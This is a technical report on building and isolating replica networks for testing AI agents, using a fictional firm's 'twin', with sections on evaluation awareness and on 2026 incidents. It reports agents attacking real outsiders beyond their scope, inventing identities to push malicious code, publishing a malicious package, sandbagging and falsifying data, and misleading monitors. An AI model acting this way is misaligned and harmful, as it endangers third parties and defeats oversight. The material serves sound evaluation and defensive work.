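| Effect of plainer limits | From 60 of 499 to 2 of 500 | From 26 of 50 to 4 of 49, on the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack |
| Main rate for GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 6.3% |

The increase probably comes from a change in the test, such as different scenarios, a different simulator or a different model set-up. The counting rule does not explain it. If the later results count only full attacks, the stricter rule should have lowered the rate. Chance is also an implausible explanation, because the first figure is based on almost 500 runs.

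The choice of scenarios could produce the whole difference. Suppose the model attacks in 52% of runs in the scenarios most likely to lead to an attack, as in the later results, and in 2% of runs in all others, a figure invented for this example. If the first group makes up a fifth of the runs, the overall rate is 12%. If it makes up 54%, the rate is about 29%, even though the model behaves the same way in each scenario. This does not show that AISI changed the mix, but it shows why both percentages depend on the scenarios as well as on Astra. Because the scenarios were designed to be difficult, neither percentage estimates how often the model would attack outsiders in ordinary use.

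The drop from 52% to 8% under plainer limits comes from the ten scenarios where an attack was already most likely, so it looks less impressive than the other test's drop from 12% to 0.4%. Readers should judge a plain instruction by comparing the same scenarios with and without it, as both tests did, rather than by comparing the 8% from one test with the 0.4% from the other.

Even the ranking of the two models depends on the test. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and planted an extra target in the surrounding test infrastructure that a well-behaved agent should leave alone. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, Astra did worse, at 29.2% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3%. The tests differ in several ways. OpenAI's targets were services inside the test's own infrastructure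 that took real effort to break into, while AISI's were outside projects that existed only in a language model's replies. A company that chose between the models using only one of these results would be relying on a test of one kind of boundary and one kind of tool.

AISI names a further limitation, caused by the simulated tools. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might not be real, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had recognised that the environment was simulated, the results would be much weaker evidence about real networks. AISI believes this may have driven some of the behaviour but that the concern remains, because in earlier incidents other models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting.

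## What the agent can tell about the replica

GPT-6 Astra's correct guesses about AISI's simulation are an example of evaluation awareness, in which an agent recognizes that it is being tested. Builders judge a replica mostly by the parts they worked on. An agent may also read certificates, timestamps and old logs that no person would think to open, so a replica that convinces its builders may not convince the agent. Malware authors exploited this weakness years before anyone tested language-model agents.

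### Malware that looks for signs of use

Malware authors don't want their programs to do anything suspicious in an analyst's sandbox. Many programs therefore checked for signs of a virtual machine, such as special device drivers. This became less useful as companies moved ordinary work onto virtual machines, because a program that avoided them would also miss worthwhile victims. Some programs instead checked for signs of a human user, such as whether the mouse pointer sat motionless in the middle of the screen or the list of recently opened files was empty.

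*Spotless Sandboxes* (Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues, 2017) tested whether traces of past use can distinguish a real computer from a sandbox. A computer in daily use accumulates warnings in its event log, deleted files in its recycle bin and the addresses of sites it has contacted. A sandbox has few of these traces because its operators restore it to the same clean state after each program they analyse. The researchers wrote a tool that counted such traces and ran it on 270 real users' systems. They also submitted it to public malware-scanning services, and it sent back results from the sandboxes of 16 vendors. They used half of the sandbox results to train a decision tree, a short series of questions about the counts, and kept the other half for testing. The tree distinguished sandboxes from real systems with 92.86% accuracy.

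That figure is nine years old and is weak evidence about current products, but the researchers' finding about repairs is more durable. An operator can't just fill in a plausible number for each trace, because many traces grow with the system's age. A three-year-old Windows installation with a four-day event log looks wrong, even if each fact is believable separately. The researchers built statistical models that estimate a system's age from its traces, and operators can use these models to make the traces agree.

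To protect privacy, the tool ignored the strongest evidence of use, such as the contents of documents, searches and messages. A language-model agent reads these as part of its job. If Calder Freight's engineers copied every file into the twin within an hour, the agent may notice that years of invoices all seem to have been created in that hour.

### What an agent learned inside AISI's sandbox

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. AISI ran the agent in a sandbox on the institute's research platform and blocked its access to the outside network, except for the language models it needed. AISI then told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there.

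| What the agent worked out | Where it found the clue |
|---|---|
| The organisation's name | Domain names in network settings and security certificates |
| An employee's full name | A username in the network settings |
| The cloud provider and the hardware | Hardware identifiers and version numbers |
| How the platform passes requests to language models | The agent's own configuration files |
| A timeline of AISI's research | The names of more than a thousand customised models |

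All of these clues came from the platform the test ran on, where a builder who had carefully copied a company's servers and mail might never have looked. After each round, AISI tried to remove the clues, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information from other places. It also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, based on its surroundings and what it knew of AISI's work.

An agent can infer from an empty environment that it is in a test, because a real server has a name, an owner and a history. Deleting everything that might identify the tester therefore doesn't solve the problem. It is probably better to replace each revealing detail with a consistent false one, so that a machine in the twin has a Calder Freight name in its settings, certificates and logs.

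The experiment shows what an agent can discover when told to look. An agent installing updates may never open a certificate, so the result doesn't show how often agents recognise a test during other work.

### Clues in the task

Some clues that an agent is being tested come from the task it is given, however good the replica is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* distinguishes these from clues in the environment. To separate the two, AISI took records of its own staff's work with Claude Code, summarised each job, and had models do the same jobs in its simulated AI company. It then showed models one real and one simulated record and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. Most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

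The models were better at recognizing a simulated record when it came from a scenario that gave the agent a chance to sabotage safety research. They often mentioned the sensitive situation and high stakes when explaining their answers. More realistic servers or tool replies can't remove that clue. The clue matters less if the agent will meet the same kind of task in real use, because the agent would be equally suspicious there. Calder Freight's propensity test has this advantage because a maintenance job that needs one more permission is an ordinary problem. An email revealing that the finance director is a thief, by contrast, would look like a test in any network.

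People are not very good at predicting which details will make a model suspect a test. *Propensity Inference* (2026) measured how features of a scenario affected how often Claude 4.5 models mentioned that they might be in a test. Threats, and conflicts between the model's goals and people's, raised the rate as expected, but at most doubled it. The researchers had expected a larger effect because the scenarios usually discussed these things explicitly and at length.

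### Why recognition does more damage to a propensity test

In a capability test, the agent has instructions to attack, and it will usually try whether or not it thinks the network is real. If the attack works against real software, it works regardless of what the agent believes. But Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model that recognizes a test may sandbag (deliberately do worse than it could) or cheat by using its knowledge that the task is a test. Sandbagging makes a failure even weaker evidence than it already was. Cheating can make a success worthless, although a reader of the transcript has a good chance of spotting it.

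In a propensity test, the agent's choice is the result, and recognition can push it in either direction. The agent may behave better because somebody is watching, or worse because nobody can get hurt. Let r be the share of runs in which the agent recognises the test, a the rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and u the rate in the other runs. The test measures

m = r × a + (1 − r) × u.

Calder Freight wants to know u, the rate at which its agent misbehaves when it has not recognised a test. This is the relevant rate if the agent will believe the real network is real, though some agents have mistaken real systems for part of a test. Suppose the agent uses an employee's password in 4% of runs and recognises the test in half of all runs. Then u could be anything from zero, if the agent misbehaves only when it has recognised the test, to 8% (4% / 0.5), if it misbehaves only when it has not. If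 it recognises the test in 90% of runs, the upper limit rises to 40%. The measured 4% is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of r, the share of runs in which the agent recognises the test. Even with that estimate, the calculation assumes that runs with and without recognition are otherwise alike.

### How to measure recognition

The simplest way to check whether a model recognizes a test is to show it a transcript after the run and ask whether it came from one. The question itself may make the model suspect a test. Evaluators can avoid this by having a second model search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but that method misses any recognition the agent doesn't write down. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that don't reason in writing mentioned tests in under 1% of runs, though their behavior didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware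 of being tested.

AISI's case study also used this method. The preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI could not see GPT-5's reasoning, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 did not suspect a test. Mentioning the possibility also doesn't show that a model believed it, because the models often raised it and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. If the agent remarks that something looks like a test, Petri's auditor may roll back the conversation, which removes the remark from the final version. AISI therefore counted mentions in the final version, in any version, and on average across versions.

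A third method is to have a model sort a mixture of real and test transcripts. Li and colleagues ask the model up to five closed questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score is the share of answers that are "test". An evaluator could then flag every transcript that scores above a chosen cut-off. The ROC curve shows, for every possible cut-off, the share of test transcripts the evaluator would catch and the share of real ones they would flag by mistake. The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and one that sorts perfectly gets 1.

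Suppose three test transcripts score 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, and three real ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Each cell below compares one test transcript with one real one.

| | Real: 0.6 | Real: 0.2 | Real: 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test: 0.6 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Test: 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The cells add up to 7.5 out of 9, so the AUROC is 0.83. Needham and colleagues published the first large benchmark of this kind in 2025, and its best overall result was coincidentally also 0.83. According to Li and colleagues, the benchmark tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and the best result on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95.

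Li and colleagues' own benchmark has 746 transcripts and covers newer models. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Each developer's newest closed model outscored that developer's older ones. The transcripts differ from Needham and colleagues', so comparing the two sets of scores doesn't show how much models improved between the studies.

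An AUROC is less sensitive to the wording of the question than a simple percentage. If mentioning a test raises every score equally, the transcripts stay in the same order and the AUROC stays the same. But the question might raise the scores of ambiguous real transcripts more than those of obvious tests, which would change the AUROC. A model might also hide what it recognises. Li and colleagues say that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested whether models answer these questions honestly.

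The choice of transcripts can also distort the score. Every judge found real transcripts written by Claude models more real than those written by other models. Which model wrote a real transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. The mix of agent transcripts and chats may also matter. Agent transcripts make up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the test ones, and the rest are chats. A program that called every agent transcript real and every chat a test would score about 0.60, so 0.5 is not quite the right baseline for this collection.

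Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look there for signs that it recognizes a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal activity of six open-weight models on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activity as a direction for scoring new prompts. At the best layer of each model, the score separated real users' prompts from those of an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7.

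At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal score was little better than a random direction at predicting which answers did. So a model that never mentions a test may still distinguish tests from real use internally. Whether the signal represents a belief about being tested is less certain, because real users' chats also differ from an honesty test in subject and style, and the direction may partly reflect those differences.

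### Recognition in the newest models

In OpenAI's simulation of its engineers' work, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original traffic, from a mixture of models, was 0.76%. Rates are much higher in tests designed to provoke deception. The system card includes results in six environments from Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour. Astra expressed awareness in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the GPT-6.2 Astra system card as finding more signs that this model knew when it was being evaluated.

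OpenAI considers a different figure more informative about its simulation. In 42.6% of comparisons, a judging model mistook the simulated version for the real one. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had mentioned tests less than a third as often as Astra, so a simulation that nearly fools Sol may still not fool Astra. A builder who uses a model to check realism needs one that recognises tests at least as well as the agent does.

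Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model expressed awareness of being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

### Whether recognition changes what the agent does

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. One way to check whether recognition affected the result is to remove the runs in which the model mentioned a test. Across all tasks in its simulation, OpenAI found 53% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. When it kept only the tasks in which neither model had shown awareness, the difference was about 57%. If Astra had behaved well only when it openly suspected a test, the difference should have shrunk.

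This evidence is only mildly reassuring, because serious flags were so rare for both models that a change of four percentage points could easily be chance. The method also keeps every run in which the model recognised the test without saying so. This is a particular problem with Astra, because OpenAI found that it had more control than Sol over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there.

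Many researchers now routinely discard runs in which the agent shows signs of knowing it is being tested. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) used language models to vet every environment for realism and another model to inspect the agent's private notes, so that runs with signs of awareness could be dropped. The paper calls this "conservative rather than foolproof". Discarding runs can change the mixture of scenarios. If an agent is suspicious mainly when the stakes are high, most of the remaining runs will be low-stakes. It is safer to report the rate both with and without the discarded runs.

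Apollo's results show how much the meaning of a low misbehaviour rate can depend on how often the agent recognises a test without saying so. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra recognised the test in 50.6% of runs and falsified no labels in those runs, its rate in the rest would be 0.34%. If it silently recognised the test in 99% of runs and again falsified labels only in the others, its rate in those others would be 17%. Nobody knows the true share, which helps to explain why Apollo does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

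Experiments that vary a test's realism don't rely on the model's own remarks, but they need a behaviour that sometimes occurs. Every model compared mentioned testing less often in AISI's improved simulation than in the original Petri. But AISI found no sabotage, so it could not measure whether greater realism changed the rate of sabotage. ANCHOR's score for harm and risk rose when its builders added realism tools, but the new emails and reports may have caused part of the increase by giving the agent more to misuse.

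A more direct experiment is to change recognition inside the model while keeping the test the same. Researchers can do this by steering, which means adding a direction such as Heidari and colleagues' to the model's activity while it writes. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the average score for expressed awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. Steering the other way had little consistent effect because the score was already close to zero. These scores measure only what the models wrote about being tested. Li and colleagues cite several other studies in which strengthening or removing such directions changed safety-relevant behaviour, which is better evidence that recognition can cause a model to act differently.

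Strong steering can damage a model, and one of Heidari and colleagues' models returned empty answers at some settings. A direction that researchers label "evaluation" may also represent something else, such as general caution, and removing it would then change behaviour for a different reason. A fair experiment therefore needs to compare the results with those from steering along a random direction at the same strength. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which Calder Freight won't have if it buys its agent from a commercial developer.

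Models can also change their behaviour without stating it in their output. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model underperformed on AI safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a monitor will catch a drop in effort, although this finding doesn't show that Astra took the tasks for tests.

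Even a clear difference between a model's behavior in tests and in real use would not show why it behaves differently. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that reacts to an accidental feature of the test from one that uses the same feature as a clue to pursue different aims in different settings. The two behave identically inside the test. Anyone retraining the model needs to know which it is, but for Calder Freight either explanation means the twin's result may not hold on the real network.

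### Checking whether the twin is recognisable

Calder Freight can measure this before it runs the propensity test. The engineers could have the agent do 30 harmless jobs on the real network, with somebody watching, and the same 30 in the twin. Using one agent for both sets keeps differences in writing style from affecting the comparison. They would then ask a model at least as capable as the agent to score the 60 transcripts, and calculate the AUROC. (Engineers can apply the same kind of sorting to logs.)

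With so few transcripts, a judge that only guessed would score between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 95% of trials. The engineers could therefore learn very little from a score of 0.60, while 0.85 would mean that the twin is easy to recognise. With 200 transcripts of each kind, the range for guessing narrows to about 0.44 to 0.56.

The judge's explanations are also useful because they may point to something the engineers can fix, such as the files that all date from one Tuesday. After any repair, the engineers should test on new jobs. They should then add transcripts of the propensity job itself. If the judge can't recognise ordinary jobs in the twin but picks out this one, the clue is in the task, and the engineers should rewrite the maintenance request before spending more on the servers.

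## Isolating the replica without spoiling the test

The twin's builders also have to decide what the agent can reach outside it. Real attackers use the internet to download tools, look up published flaws and receive what they steal. Workers, and agents that do their jobs, need it for updates and manuals. If Calder Freight cuts its twin off completely, an agent may fail only because it couldn't fetch a program that any intruder could download in a minute, but if the firm leaves the connection open, the agent may reach people who never agreed to take part in a test.

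Cutting the replica's internet connection usually makes an attacker look weaker than it is. Leaving it open can make the attacker look stronger, since agents may find published solutions to the exercise, as they did in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' training network. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled access is sometimes critical because threat scenarios lose fidelity without it. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that such access can harm outsiders.

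### AISI's incident of July 2026

In late July 2026, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on them, 122 runs in all. Each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* says AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

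On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then searched all 122 runs for similar behaviour.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
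|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It researched the open-source project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people, and tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected a file was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented it.

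GPT-5.6 Sol took two smaller actions. One was to use an access token that another developer's agent had left in public and register accounts with outside providers. The other was to make a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, although the set-up never worked. OpenAI notes that the task required neither.

The agents were trying to solve the range, which AISI had made harder than it intended. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was no solution within the permitted scope. This may have turned a test of what the agents could do into a test of whether they would break the rules. But the prompt doesn't fully explain their behavior, because some agents did the same even when they had the instructions they needed.

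The runs in the table were not independent, so it does not establish that Mythos 5 oversteps in about a fifth of such runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Resetting the range between runs could not remove anything an agent had left on the public internet. An open connection can therefore make a test's statistics unreliable as well as endanger outsiders.

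### A fictional company with a real domain

Irregular tests unreleased models for several AI developers. In one of its scenarios, the agent helped a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach a production database. The engineers chose a fictional company name and checked that nobody was using it, but they missed a little-known real domain with the same name. The agent's instructions gave the name along with internal addresses for the simulated target. The agent stayed inside the simulation in nearly all runs, but in a handful it went to the real site instead and broke in.

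It could do so only because of a second mistake, a misconfiguration that had left the test machines connected to the internet although the developers had told their models there was no access. The agent could not have reached the real site without that connection, and it would have had less reason to look for that site if the name had been different.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four such runs, all by Claude Opus 4.7. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online, and took credentials and several hundred rows of production data. OpenAI reports that one of its models exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then used credentials it had found to operate the site. Irregular does not think these break-ins show remarkable capability, because the site lacked several common protections.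 It also estimates that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, so a short trial run would probably have missed them.

A name that nobody owns can also cause trouble. In another Irregular scenario, a document told the fictional company's new developers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package didn't exist. Mythos 5 reasoned that the company's machines would install a package it published under that name, so it uploaded a malicious one to the real registry, where it remained for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including a security company's scanner. Mythos 5 stole credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into that company's systems.

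In a third scenario, an unreleased Anthropic model could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 other targets online before breaking into one company's application. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after it could not abort its task. Anthropic found this incident late because the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs with internet access. A wider search of 481 million found no other incidents as serious.

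### Whether the agents thought the outside world was real

AISI could not say when its agents understood that their actions were real, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional test. It called its early analysis "a mixed picture".

Anthropic has revised its explanation of its own incidents after studying them in more detail. In July it attributed them mainly to faulty set-ups, because the models had written that the systems they attacked were part of the simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on those statements. Mythos 5 had found genuine security certificates on the real internet, but took them as a sign of a simulation because it did not recognise the organisations that issued them. It interpreted the date, 2026, the same way. When researchers showed the same tool outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies were much more likely to judge the systems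 real.

The researchers also edited the evidence at points in the transcripts and restarted the models from there. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to go ahead.

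The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a full replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped the attack. In most reruns from earlier points, however, it continued, so it may have stopped by chance.

A more faithful range makes it harder for an agent to tell where the range ends. If the prompt falsely says there is no internet access, the agent also has a reason to treat anything it reaches as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore recommends phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. The prompt should also list the permitted targets and actions.

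Such wording does little harm to a capability test, provided the test was never meant to measure the forbidden routes. In a propensity test, it may remove the behaviour under study, as AISI's later simulations of the same conduct showed. Calder Freight therefore has to protect outsiders by technical means instead.

### Reserved names and addresses

A builder can prevent the simplest accidents by using names and addresses that no outsider can own. Internet standards reserve domain names ending in .test, .example and .invalid, so nobody can register a public website under them. The standards also set aside addresses beginning with 192.0.2, 198.51.100 and 203.0.113 for documentation. Even if somebody leaves the replica connected to the internet by mistake, a request to one of these names or addresses should reach nobody. Addresses beginning with 10 or 192.168 are reserved for private networks.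 A request to one of them can't reach a stranger's website, but it could reach a printer in the tester's office if the office network uses the same addresses.

But a company whose email addresses all end in .test looks invented. Where that matters, the builder can register an ordinary-looking domain, which costs a few pounds a year, and make it resolve to a machine in the replica. If a document in the replica mentions a package, the builder should also supply that package or make sure that nobody can publish under its name. Irregular now wants to recheck names before every run, because a domain that was unregistered in March may belong to a business in June.

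This problem is harder in a twin of a real company, because nearly every name in it belongs to somebody. Calder Freight's copied mail contains real customers' addresses, and its copied scripts may hold keys that work on the firm's real cloud account. The engineers should replace the keys and set up the twin's own DNS to direct every known address to a machine inside the twin. They should also block all other traffic, since an agent can bypass DNS by connecting directly to an IP address.

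Reserved names would probably have prevented the attacks on the company that shared the fictional target's name. They would not have stopped the model that scanned 9,000 unrelated targets, or AISI's agents, which searched for a real project.

### Six ways to limit the connection

| Choice | Whom it protects | What it removes from the test |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | All outsiders, unless the agent breaks out of the sandbox | Downloads, searches, outside servers, attacks through suppliers |
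| Allow-list (the agent can reach only named sites) | Everyone except the people who use those sites | Every site that the builder did not think to name |
| Local package mirror (stored copies of public software) | The public registry and its users, because the agent cannot upload anything | Rare or very new software, and attacks that publish a package |
| Recorded web pages | The sites' owners and users, because the agent reads only copies | Later news, unexpected searches, logging in and posting |
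| Simulated services (imitation websites, mail and people) | Outsiders, even when the agent attacks | The variety and unpredictability of real sites and people |
| Supervised live access | Outsiders, if the supervisor notices in time | Very little, except what would have happened after a run is stopped |

The protection in the last five rows depends on blocking every other route out. Even the protection in the first row can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Disconnecting a machine can also introduce artefacts. In the strictest setting of a sandbox tool from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, some machines have no network card and nothing keeps their clocks in step. If the clocks in a copied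 Windows network drifted more than about five minutes apart, the network would normally start refusing logins, and an agent might fail for that reason alone.

The safety of an allow-list depends on what an agent can do on the permitted sites. A builder who wanted agents to download tools would naturally list GitHub and PyPI, where the two worst incidents took place. A mirror is safer because the agent can download software from it but can't publish to the original site. The mirror should store its packages in advance, since one that fetches missing packages on request still passes information out.

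A mirror has to be nearly complete, though. Suppose it holds 95% of the packages agents ask for, and a run needs 20 of them. If each is equally likely to be missing, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. An agent can often use a substitute or write its own tool, but that takes time a real attacker wouldn't lose. The builder should therefore log every request the replica refuses, so that after a failed run an engineer can check whether any of them would have helped. However, an agent that knows it has no internet may not ask, so an empty log doesn't prove that isolation made no difference.

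Recorded pages have an advantage over the live web for comparing models because every agent reads the same material and the builder can leave out published solutions. The recording should include the documentation for all the software in the replica. An engineer can find gaps in the recording by checking which requests were refused.

Simulated services suit a propensity test because the agent can take the harmful step without harming anyone, but the agent may guess that they are simulated. Anthropic recreated parts of the summer's incidents with simulations and found that Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act in about 80% of runs of one misconfigured exercise. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. In a simulated repeat of the package attack, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were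 right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real internet.

Live access preserves the most realism but requires the most supervision. Nearly everything an agent does in an attack exercise looks malicious, and Irregular found that existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate steps. An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the run, and they missed the package attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. When an outside tester's evaluation of an unreleased Anthropic model needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester now decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

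Stopping runs affects the score, and the stops are probably not random, because agents that try the most unusual routes are the most likely to trigger one. If 20 of 50 runs succeed and the monitor stops 5 others, the success rate without the monitor could be anywhere from 40% (if all five would have failed) to 50% (if all five would have succeeded). A builder can report both figures.

Calder Freight can do without live access. For the capability test, it could provide a mirror with the tools a hijacker would want, recorded documentation, and a machine that stands in for the hijacker's outside server and can receive the payroll data. The propensity test needs the maintenance agent's usual update servers, which a mirror can imitate, and a simulated mailbox for messages to suppliers. Neither arrangement can test an attack that begins by breaking into a real supplier, but the firm has no right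 to run that test anyway.

### AISI's changes of October 2026

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October 2026, it announced that it had completed the first phase of its security work, with NCSC support, and could resume most evaluations. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor evaluations as they ran, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments.

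The network controls are meant to keep as much realism as the tests need. Inside its ranges, AISI had planned fine-grained controls that can allow some connections and refuse others, rather than turning all access on or off. It already used such controls in all its other evaluations. Internet access used to be the default in cyber testing, but staff must now justify it for each test. The monitoring addresses late detection. In July, general security monitoring caught the agent by its unusual traffic only after days of activity. A monitor built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the first action outside the evaluation's scope. The design changes include limiting in advance what an agent could do if it ignored its instructions, and checking that each task has a solution.

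Anthropic's rules for outside testers set a stricter default. A cyber evaluation should have no connection except to the model, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. Before the real runs, the tester should also have the model try to break out of the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends using short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. This advice suits a small firm such as Calder Freight, whose engineers could practise disconnecting the twin before the agent runs in it.

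OpenAI went further and decided in October to stop giving frontier models internet access during training, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This protects outsiders, but it may also widen the gap between the conditions in which a model learns and those in which people use it.

New controls also make old and new scores harder to compare. If a model does worse on a range after AISI restricts the connection, the cause may be the model or the missing tools. AISI could tell which by rerunning an older model under the new controls and comparing its two scores. If they are about the same, the restriction probably had little effect on that model, though it could still lower the score of a newer model that relies more on outside tools.

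## Measuring how closely a given replica matches

Calder Freight's engineers have built and isolated their twin, and before relying on it they need to find out where it differs from the real network. There is still no agreed quantitative measure of fidelity for cyber environments. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) expresses only limited confidence that testbed results apply to production systems, because builders seldom state their fidelity claims in a form that evidence could disprove. Instead of claiming that "the twin is realistic", the engineers can make a claim they can check, such as "every firewall rule on a route to the payroll database is the same in both networks".

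An audit therefore has to combine several partial measures. The table starts with the easiest, so that engineers can fix obvious errors before they run the harder checks.

| Check | What it requires from the real network | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare inventories | Lists of hosts, versions, accounts and security controls | The right parts, wrongly connected |
| 2. Compare permitted connections | Firewall rules and login rights | Software that doesn't work as it should |
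| 3. Compare events and timings | A few weeks of logs | The order of events, and very rare events |
| 4. Do the same job in both | Permission to do one harmless job | Anything the job doesn't touch |
| 5. Train a classifier on the logs | Logs from many days and machines | Anything that leaves no trace in the logs |
| 6. Run tests with known answers | An old security test, or permission for harmless attacks | Routes that nobody knows about |

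The engineers should set the acceptable difference for each measure before they see the results, because afterward they will be tempted to accept whatever they find.

### Inventories and permitted connections

The engineers begin by exporting the same lists from both networks. Because the twin has only a tenth of the hosts, they should compare roles rather than machines. Suppose the firm's 400 hosts fill 20 roles, such as office laptop, backup server and payroll database, and the twin covers 19 of them, or 95%. The engineers can then decide whether the missing role, say a server that prints delivery labels, matters. They should take the lists from a scan of each network rather than from the firm's documentation. The builders probably worked from that documentation, so any error in it would appear in both lists and the comparison would miss it.

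This is also a good time to write down the planned attack step by step. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* notes that doing so routinely reveals assets missing from the test environment.

Next come the connections. Let R be the set of connections that the real network permits and T the set that the twin permits, where a connection consists of a source role, a destination role and a service. Then

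precision = (connections in both R and T) / (connections in T)

recall = (connections in both R and T) / (connections in R).

Suppose the real network permits 80 connections, the twin permits 75, and 72 connections appear in both. Precision is 72/75, or 96%, and recall is 72/80, or 90%. The two figures also show the direction of the bias, because the three extra connections that lower precision can only give an attacker more paths through the twin, while the eight missing ones that lower recall remove paths.

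Both scores look good, but they weight every connection equally. Seven of the eight missing connections might lead to printers, while the eighth is a trust relationship, meaning that the payroll database accepts logins from the backup server. If every route to the payroll database ends with that login, the twin has no route to it. The agent will fail, and the firm will wrongly conclude that its payroll is safe.

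The engineers can reduce this risk by giving each connection a weight w that reflects its importance for the claim:

weighted recall = (sum of w over connections in both R and T) / (sum of w over connections in R).

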